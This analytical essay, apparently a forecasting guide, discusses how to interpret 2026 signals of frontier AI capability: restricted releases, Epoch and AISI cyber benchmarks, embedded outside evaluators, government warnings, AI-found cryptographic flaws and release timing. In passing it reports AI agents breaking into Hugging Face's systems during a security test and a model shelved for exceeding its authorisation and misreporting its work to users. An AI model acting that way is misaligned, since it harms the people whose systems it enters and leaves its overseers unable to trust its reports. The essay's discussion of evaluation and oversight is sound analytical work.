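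The false-alarm rate also changes when companies copy one another. According to a timeline OpenAI published six months after announcing GPT-2, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built a similar system, GROVER, and also withheld its large versions. Neither decision required a new advance in capability. By 2026 the custom had faded enough that Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called Glasswing a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models.

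Restricting a model was therefore unusual in April 2026, which is partly why it was informative. Anthropic has restricted every Mythos model since. If it restricts the next one too, forecasters should hardly change their estimates, because Anthropic would probably do that whether or not the model was ahead of trend.

### Was Mythos Preview as good at security work as Anthropic claimed?

Two months after the launch, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence. It separates vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw) from exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. An attacker needs both, but the evidence for the two is very different.

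To measure exploit development, Epoch adapted the ECI method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test that skill. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The gap between the two models may be more certain than their overlapping intervals imply. Epoch measured both models against the same trend line, so an error in the line would move both estimates together. Epoch calls Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

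The index also depends partly on Anthropic's own reporting. Much of the jump came from the benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, simulated networks run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic created. Epoch took the model's perfect score on SCONE-Bench from Anthropic's statement that the model had succeeded on every case tested. But Epoch also left out some results that favoured the model. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch could not include that result because the institute had not published the average score that Epoch's method needed.

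The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was much stronger than an early checkpoint, a version saved before development finished. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, but some of those results came from the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The comparison changed when the AI Security Institute tested the April version.

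Saturation hid the rest of the difference, because both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Faulty questions can also make a perfect score impossible. Epoch found, for example, that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks were described too vaguely to solve reliably. Two newer and harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the models clearly. A forecaster who took the early ties as proof of exaggeration would have had to reverse that conclusion within weeks.

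Sceptics also argued that no cyber catastrophe followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the public could not use.

Later scores suggest that the restriction depended as much on the lack of safeguards as on the model's skill. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete security tasks, Epoch lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%. Anthropic now reports 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. If the tasks have stayed comparable, Opus 5.5 scores more than twice as high as the model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April, yet customers can use it because safeguards block the riskiest requests. A restricted release shows that a company's safeguards are not yet adequate for its model. That can happen because the model is unusually strong or because the safeguards are late, and only the first reason is new evidence about capability.

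### What the partners reported

Discovery is harder to measure because no unsaturated public benchmark tests how well a model finds flaws in source code. Epoch instead counted the high and critical vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It was likely to rise further, since a flaw can take time to appear in the public record.

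The timing could reflect a jump in either ability or spending. The number of flaws found is the amount of searching multiplied by the number found per unit of searching. In May the total was 3.62 times the baseline. If partners searched 3.62 times as much, the model was no more productive than whatever they had used before. If they searched twice as much, productivity rose by 81%. Anthropic's credits paid for a lot of extra searching, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme, Daybreak.

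Spending does not fully explain the spike either. People usually find the easy flaws first, so the number found per dollar should fall as the search widens. If it held steady, that would suggest the tools had improved somewhat. A fair test would give an older model the same code and budget. Without such a test, we can infer little about Mythos Preview from the size of the spike.

Some partners described their experience in words:

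- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw.
- Palo Alto Networks reported a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing several frontier models, including OpenAI's.
- Amazon Web Services found the model better than its predecessors, even on some of the company's most thoroughly tested systems.
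- Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, noted that the model could recognise when several minor flaws added up to a serious one.

These reports do not deserve equal weight. Amazon sells access to Mythos Preview through its cloud service and gains if customers want it. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and its report doesn't isolate Mythos Preview's performance. Mozilla's report is more useful because it includes both high praise and a specific limit that an advertisement would have left out.

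The least favorable account came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and made four false reports. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

That finding is better evidence of how much Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors than of how good it was in absolute terms. Curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. If those scanners had caught nearly everything, even a perfect successor would have had little left to find. Epoch concludes that earlier AI systems were already very good at discovering flaws. The startup AISLE similarly argues that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising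 a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code without knowing it exists.

The sceptics have a good case about discovery, where nobody has shown a large improvement on a fixed budget, but they were wrong about exploit development. Epoch does find that Mythos Preview produced fewer false reports than earlier models and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. Even the curl maintainers, despite the four mistakes, said there were few false positives. More accurate reports could matter a good deal, because by June Anthropic was describing checking, disclosing and repairing flaws as the bottleneck.

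A forecaster in April could reasonably have raised their estimate of the model's security skills because of the restricted release. The partner list and the hashes justified a larger increase than the restriction alone. None of this evidence measured how far ahead the model was, and nearly all of it concerned security.

### Do outside evaluators learn more than customers?

Customers use a model on work they know well, and they can report failures, as the curl maintainers did. But they usually see only a finished product. Until recently, outside evaluators also often tested the final version, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The AI companies have since begun to let evaluators work inside their offices.

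In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of METR's staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the published conclusions.

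METR began studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

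OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower programme covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, also with limits on what its team can see.

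| Outsiders | What they can examine | Time | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners | The model, on their own software | Months | Their own experience, as far as they are able to share it |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff | Eleven weeks | Conclusions, with evidence that Anthropic may redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Four months | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
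| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Six weeks | Results for released models only |

The restriction on Transluce matters most to forecasters. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about it. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

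Apollo's staff cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable.

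Critics consider this too little. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

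Assessors' reports may also come late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors disclosed them. This delay is sensible for security flaws, but it makes the reports less useful as early evidence. The assessments also concentrate on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't, so a reassuring report would not show whether a model is very strong or ordinary.

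Redaction has not always been a serious problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR found that, with noted exceptions, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted METR's autumn report much more heavily, though METR could still share its main conclusions. That report covered the speed of AI research, the subject competitors and forecasters most want to know about, while the spring report covered the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside companies.

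Forecasters can therefore use METR's autumn conclusions as the judgement of a well-informed outsider, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions add little to the case for fast progress, because almost any company with trade secrets could say, as Anthropic did, that the material could help other developers.

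Britain's Parliament has had the same difficulty. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

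## What do government previews, warnings and restrictions show?

Byrne's committee was still waiting for Anthropic's evidence in December, but other parts of government have tested leading models or received private briefings about them. The public often learns only that officials are worried. How much evidence their worry adds to a company's own claims depends on what the officials had seen and what else might have prompted them to act.

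| What officials did | What they had to go on | What it adds to the company's claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested the model and published the results | The model itself | A new measurement | Britain's tests of Mythos Preview, April and May |
| Acted on a briefing | Mainly the company's own evidence | Some sign that informed people found the claims plausible | The US warning to banks, April |
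| Restricted a release | Often unclear | Evidence of concern, but little about how strong the model is | GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, June |
| Received a routine preview | The model or a description of it | Almost nothing until results appear | OpenAI's briefings, July |

### The April warning to banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting in Washington. According to a Reuters report carried by RTÉ, the meeting was meant to ensure that the banks knew the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. The chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Anthropic's named launch partners, could not attend.

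The Fed went without access to Anthropic's Mythos model for at least three months, according to a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). On 15 July, Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still asking for access.

Other officials may have known more, since Anthropic said it had been talking to the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks that Anthropic-class AI now poses a systemic cyber* argues that the alarm rested on Anthropic's own materials. The Fed's lack of access fits that account but doesn't rule out a private test by another agency.

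Forecasters already knew Anthropic's claims when news of the meeting came out, and officials who had only those claims to rely on would have reacted the same way if Anthropic had exaggerated. Suppose the meeting had a 60% chance of happening if the claims were true and a 50% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so a forecaster who thought the claims were 36% likely to be true after the restricted release would raise that to 40%.

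Officials also don't need to be convinced that a danger is real before they warn about it. If a warning would prevent 50 times as much harm as the effort and embarrassment of giving it, it is worth giving whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 2%. This warning took less effort than most, because most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings. Part of the worry also concerned the banks more than the model. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money. An outage would be just as damaging if an ordinary model caused it.

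The best reason to take the warning more seriously is that the administration was fighting with Anthropic at the time. CryptoSlate reports that the Treasury moved to stop using the company's products on 2 March, under a presidential directive, and that Bessent announced the break publicly. He had no obvious motive to promote Anthropic's model five weeks later. But that doesn't show he knew what the model could do, and an official who distrusts a company may be more willing than most to believe that its product is dangerous.

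A demonstration lets officials watch a model perform a task, but the company chooses the task. In June Anthropic showed Mythos to Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. According to The News International's *It's scary* (2026), the company told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then found and repaired the same flaw. Garbarino came out visibly shaken. However, one successful demonstration doesn't show how often the model fails.

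### Britain's own tests

Britain's AI Security Institute measured failures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 leading systems over two years, so the institute's decision to test Mythos Preview did not indicate anything unusual. The results were informative because, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out, the institute had early access and could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tests.

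The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute called this result continued improvement.

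It saw a bigger jump on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Only Mythos Preview had completed the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for Mythos Preview's three successes, although three is a small number. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had about ten attempts each and never finished. If all three models had been equally good, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview only about 3% of the time. Its higher average number of steps makes luck even less likely.

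The test networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. This limits how far the results support the April warning, since large banks are presumably among the better-defended targets. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first.

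In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (results quoted by Shah, 2026, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement from three successes to six on The Last Ones proves little, because more than a third of the time two equally good models would differ by at least three successes. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

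The institute also estimated in November 2025 that time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

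These measurements support the claim of a shift in AI cyber capability, as does Epoch's analysis, which drew partly on the institute's tests. They are benchmark scores produced by a government, so a forecaster should add them to the trend data and not count them again as an official endorsement.

### Two restrictions in June

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking.

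OpenAI's staggered launch resembled Anthropic's restricted release in April, but Anthropic chose to give up sales, whereas officials made the decision in June and OpenAI bore most of the cost. Officials lose little if an ordinary model reaches customers a few weeks late, so they can tolerate many false alarms.

It is also unclear what the officials had seen. Three days after Altman's message, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models. If this was the officials' first look, they had asked for the restriction before testing anything. *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg article from July, adds that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before it released GPT-5.6. The changes suggest some real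 scrutiny, but they could have concerned safeguards or the list of customers, which would reveal little about the model's strength.

Anthropic received a formal order instead of a request. CNBC reported that in June the company had to disable Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, the version it had released more broadly. The order, an export control directive, cited "national security authorities". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected "trusted partners", and by 30 June the government had lifted the controls entirely.

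The safeguards, the negotiations or the officials' opinions probably changed during June, since nothing suggests that the models became weaker. Any of these could also help explain why the government imposed the controls. The administration was also inconsistent about Anthropic. FedScoop reported that the Pentagon still classed the company as a supply chain risk after Lutnick had indicated that it and President Trump were "in tune".

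Forecasters should not count the two restrictions as separate signals either. Both came from the same administration in the same month, after the April alarm and around the time of a new executive order on AI. A policy change explains both more simply than two capability shifts would.

Later measurements offer only a partial check. Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic had to disable, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch's trend line for leading models had reached about 162 by June, so Fable 5 was almost exactly on trend. Its cyber skills may still have been unusual, since the index covers many other abilities.

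The British institute's May results predate both GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, so they cannot show whether either model's cyber skills justified the alarm. A forecaster who keeps a record of false alarms should mark both cases as unresolved. Counting them as successes because officials acted would assume that the alarm was justified, which is what the record is supposed to test.

### What is a routine preview worth?

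Suppose officials ask for an early look at 60% of models that are far ahead of trend and 5% of those that aren't. A request then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the probability that a model is far ahead of trend from a prior of 10% to 57%. If officials later decide to preview every leading model, both rates become 100% and the ratio falls to 1. News of a preview then leaves the forecast at 10%, even if the tests have become more thorough.

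Government previews of new AI models have become much more routine in the United States. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release, so a preview of either company's next model has been unremarkable for some time. Trump's executive order of June 2026 relied on voluntary review, an approach Bessent defended before the Senate. As more companies volunteer, forecasters learn less from hearing that one of them has done so.

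Altman would have had good reasons to brief Washington in July even if OpenAI's next family of models was ordinary. The company planned for him to tell the administration and members of Congress about the models, and Chris Lehane, its head of global public affairs, promised "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work. At the time, officials were writing a framework for safety reviews, OpenAI wanted a single national standard, and the Chinese startup Moonshot had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones.

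The useful part of that news was its timing, which meant OpenAI had a new model family close enough to completion to describe. Lehane's phrase was too vague for any later result to confirm or refute.

Routine testing can still help forecasters, because companies can't choose which results the public sees if a government body tests every leading model and publishes every result. The British institute comes closer to this than the US government does. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, had reported in August that many details of the process were confidential.

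Without knowing the criteria for review, outsiders can't tell whether a review was automatic or something had alarmed the reviewers. A launch that goes ahead on schedule is also hard to interpret. The reviewers may have found nothing, or they may have found a problem and failed to persuade the company to delay, since it took part voluntarily.

A departure from the routine, such as a review that takes three times as long as usual, can still be informative. But a forecaster has to know how long reviews usually take and consider explanations for a delay that are unrelated to the model's capability. For example, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after the administration picked him, and that kind of turmoil could delay a review of any model.

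### Did AI find the flaws behind the December warning?

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

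It was tempting to treat this as news of a great leap in AI, but the agencies had written only that AI companies made the disclosures. That left at least three explanations:

- The agencies meant the papers Anthropic had published on 30 November, which described a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new standards. In that case there was nothing new to count.
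- People at AI companies had found new weaknesses with little help from their models, and the news was about mathematics.
- Unreleased models had found new weaknesses, which would be direct evidence of what those models could do.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, ruled out the first explanation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid and distinguished it from Anthropic's papers. He left it to the NSA to say who had made the discovery. Also on 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, which was a fair reading of the public evidence that day.

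Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the link to AI on 5 December. They wrote in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", and that the government's announcement had referred to these discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). The Financial Times had reported the connection two days earlier (Constantin, 2026).

An illustrative calculation shows why the three days mattered. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that some company has an unreleased model far ahead of trend in mathematics. The forecaster assumes that a warning caused by a model's discovery has a 16% chance of appearing if this hypothesis is true and a 2% chance if it is false, and that a similar warning with another cause has a 6% chance either way. On 2 December the forecaster could not tell which kind of warning had appeared, so the likelihood ratio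 was (16 + 6)/(2 + 6), or 2.75, and the probability rose to 23%. Once the companies confirmed the link to a model's discovery, the ratio became 16/2, or 8, and the probability rose to 47%. If the warning had turned out to have another cause, the probability would have returned to 10%.

A forecaster who had followed the subject would have found the news less surprising. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but the December discoveries did. Two companies also made the December discoveries separately, which makes a fluke less likely.

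The number of official statements adds much less evidence. Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the NSA's call, but these included Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and the administration coordinated its statement of 5 December with theirs. Most of these statements trace back to the same disclosures, though Whitehouse's judgement that the discovery was valid would count for more if British experts had checked it themselves.

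The companies' changes to their own systems are somewhat more persuasive. Both have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would have had to move eventually, so they are only doing it sooner, but a company that doubted its own findings would have little reason to hurry. The British agency, by contrast, kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. That decision reflects its judgement of how soon attackers could exploit the weaknesses, and the models could still have done something mathematically impressive.

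Constantin reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders don't know how many attempts the discoveries took or how much of the work the researchers did themselves. A forecaster can record that by late 2026 unreleased models could at least help experts find new weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, but has no basis for saying how far ahead of the public models the unreleased ones are.

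## What do release dates, delays and results from unreleased models reveal?

How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones depends partly on release lag, the time between a company finishing a model and releasing it to the public. Trend charts usually leave out this lag. Epoch AI, for example, plots each model at its release date, which may be months after the company first had the model.

A constant lag would do little harm to forecasts. If companies held every model for three months before release, the trend line would be three months late, but its slope would be right. With scores on the ECI rising 14 points a year, companies' newest internal models would normally be about 3.5 points ahead of public ones, and their time horizons would be about 1.8 times as long. A forecaster therefore learns almost nothing from hearing only that a company has a better model in-house than the ones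 it sells.

### Five months of progress in two

Changes in the lag between completing a model and releasing it cause the distortion. Suppose a company improves its models by a steady 14 points a year and completes a new one every five months. It holds the first for five months before releasing it, perhaps for safety tests, and the second for only two.

| Model | Completed | Released | Lag | Apparent rate of progress since the last release |
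|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 January | 1 June | 5 months | – |
| Second | 1 June | 1 August | 2 months | 35 points a year |
| Third | 1 November | 1 April | 5 months | 9 points a year |

The second model comes out two months after the first, although five months of development separate them:

time between releases = time between completions + new lag − old lag = 5 + 2 − 5 = 2 months

Those five months of work brought a gain of 5.8 points. A forecaster who goes by release dates sees that gain in two months and may conclude that progress has become two and a half times as fast. When the lag returns to five months for the third model, the same steady progress looks like a slowdown.

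Changes in release lag mostly mislead people who judge the pace of progress from the last two or three launches, because the error shrinks over longer periods. Epoch's current trend covers about two years. If the typical lag fell from five months to two in that time, 27 months of development would appear in 24 months of releases, and the true rate would be 12.4 points a year instead of 14. That difference is worth correcting, but it would not make steady progress look explosive.

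Companies rarely publish completion dates, and "completion" is vague because developers refine a model for weeks or months after its initial training. They often do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. GPT-4 finished initial training about seven months before its release in March 2023, but that version was not yet the product customers got. Forecasters should choose one stage to count as completion and use it for every model.

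### The leak of Claude Mythos

An accidental leak gave outsiders rare evidence of when a model finished training. On 26 March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a public data store. In one of them, a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, Anthropic wrote that training was complete, that the model scored dramatically higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and that it was expensive to run and not ready for general release. A spokesperson then confirmed that early customers were testing the model.

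Training had therefore ended by 26 March, 12 days before the official announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version to the public in June, at least nine weeks after training ended. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic describes June's Mythos 5 as an update of Mythos Preview, which it never sold to the public. A chart of public releases would date the whole improvement to June.

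The leaked Anthropic draft was an announcement that became public early. It already had headings and a publication date, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the files were "early drafts of content considered for publication". Forecasters should therefore discount its praise for the model as much as they would in any launch document, even though people tend to treat leaks as more candid than announcements. Anthropic probably did not leak it on purpose, since the same data store held a file about an employee's parental leave.

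The draft's practical details are more useful than its praise. Anthropic already planned to start with cyber defenders, so the restricted release was not a response to the publicity. But the draft also mentioned the running cost, so anyone who had read about that in March should have been somewhat less impressed by the April restriction.

The partner list and the hashes of unrepaired flaws were the only new evidence in April for forecasters who had already raised their forecasts in March because of the phrase "step change".

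### Why do launches bunch together?

A company needs a finished model before it can launch one, but the choice of day often has little to do with the model.

- Rivals' launches matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week in February, as Nolan notes. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets Google's move to monthly releases as an effort to match its competitors' speed.
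- A company that is about to raise money or meet customers has a reason to announce early. The files that Anthropic exposed included plans for a retreat at which European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.
- A finished model may have to wait for computing power. Safety work competes for the same machines: in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.
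- Safety tests can hold up one model while developers finish the next, so that both become ready for launch together.
- Governments can ask for a delay, as the White House did with GPT-5.6. By July, according to Constantin (2026), in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, Altman was pressing officials for speedy approval of the next model.

A model can have different release dates in different regions. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by four companies from June 2018 to May 2026, some of which reached Europe late or not at all. The date of the first public release anywhere is the sensible one to use for measuring capability.

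The number of launches is a poor measure of progress. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) reports an average of 38 days between frontier releases in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. If that trend continued, a new frontier model would come out every day by 2029, though Segreto warns that this extrapolation is partly misleading. The gap would halve if twice as many companies were counted, or if each company sold its models in twice as many sizes, even if no company's best model improved.

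The investor Tunguz found no upward trend since November 2025 in monthly release counts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This doesn't contradict Segreto, because a rise earlier in 2025 would still make the 2026 average higher than 2025's. Tunguz also measured the time between large advances, meaning gains of at least three points on the firm's Intelligence Index, and got a median of about 3.5 months. At Segreto's pace, that is roughly 13 frontier launches for every large advance, although the two writers count different sets of models. The time between large advances is a better guide to the rate of progress than the number of launches.

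Launch dates can badly mislead in both directions, as Google's year shows. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had released four of its small Flash models in 106 days but still had not released its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due in June. Google's best public model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, and industry insiders were asking whether the company could still catch up.

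They had some reason to ask, but the forecasting firm FutureSearch had pointed out in August that Google's last two major models had both gone straight to first place on that index. Gemini 4 Carbon did the same on 28 October, less than eight weeks after Fortune's article, though only selected users could try it. Google's researchers can't have gone from trailing to leading in eight weeks, so much of the work behind Gemini 4 must have been under way while the company looked stuck.

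Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found only a small gain in intelligence and ranked the model third. Neon's main attraction was its price, since it matched the leading Claude models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Carbon had been the large advance, scoring nine points above its predecessor. A forecaster who counted each of the four launches as a large advance would have badly overestimated Google's pace.

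### Two delays at OpenAI

On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra, its next major model, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI also wanted stronger controls before it continued, because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.

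OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

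A forecaster who took the August delay as a sign of weakness would have been proved wrong within a month. The delay did not show that Astra was strong either, since OpenAI would have needed to repair its controls after the Hugging Face incident even if Astra had been ordinary.

OpenAI also paused some training. A pause delays the model's completion and so puts the company behind where it would have been, whereas a late launch only lengthens the release lag. OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models for two weeks. At the current rate, that delays progress by about half a point on the ECI, which is too little for outsiders to notice. It paused its largest run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

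The second delay was the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported it on 28 September in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

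OpenAI could have used safety to excuse a disappointing model, and it published no scores that would rule this out. But "we need more time" would have been a less embarrassing excuse than admitting that the model deceives people. In general, a delay is only weak evidence of a weak model, because safety problems can delay strong models too. If, hypothetically, weak models missed their planned dates 50% of the time and strong ones 35%, a delay would raise the probability that a model is weak from 20% to only 26%.

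A cancelled model also makes two rounds of development look like one jump on a chart of public models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so whatever it learned from building that model shows up in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

### What does a machine-checked proof settle?

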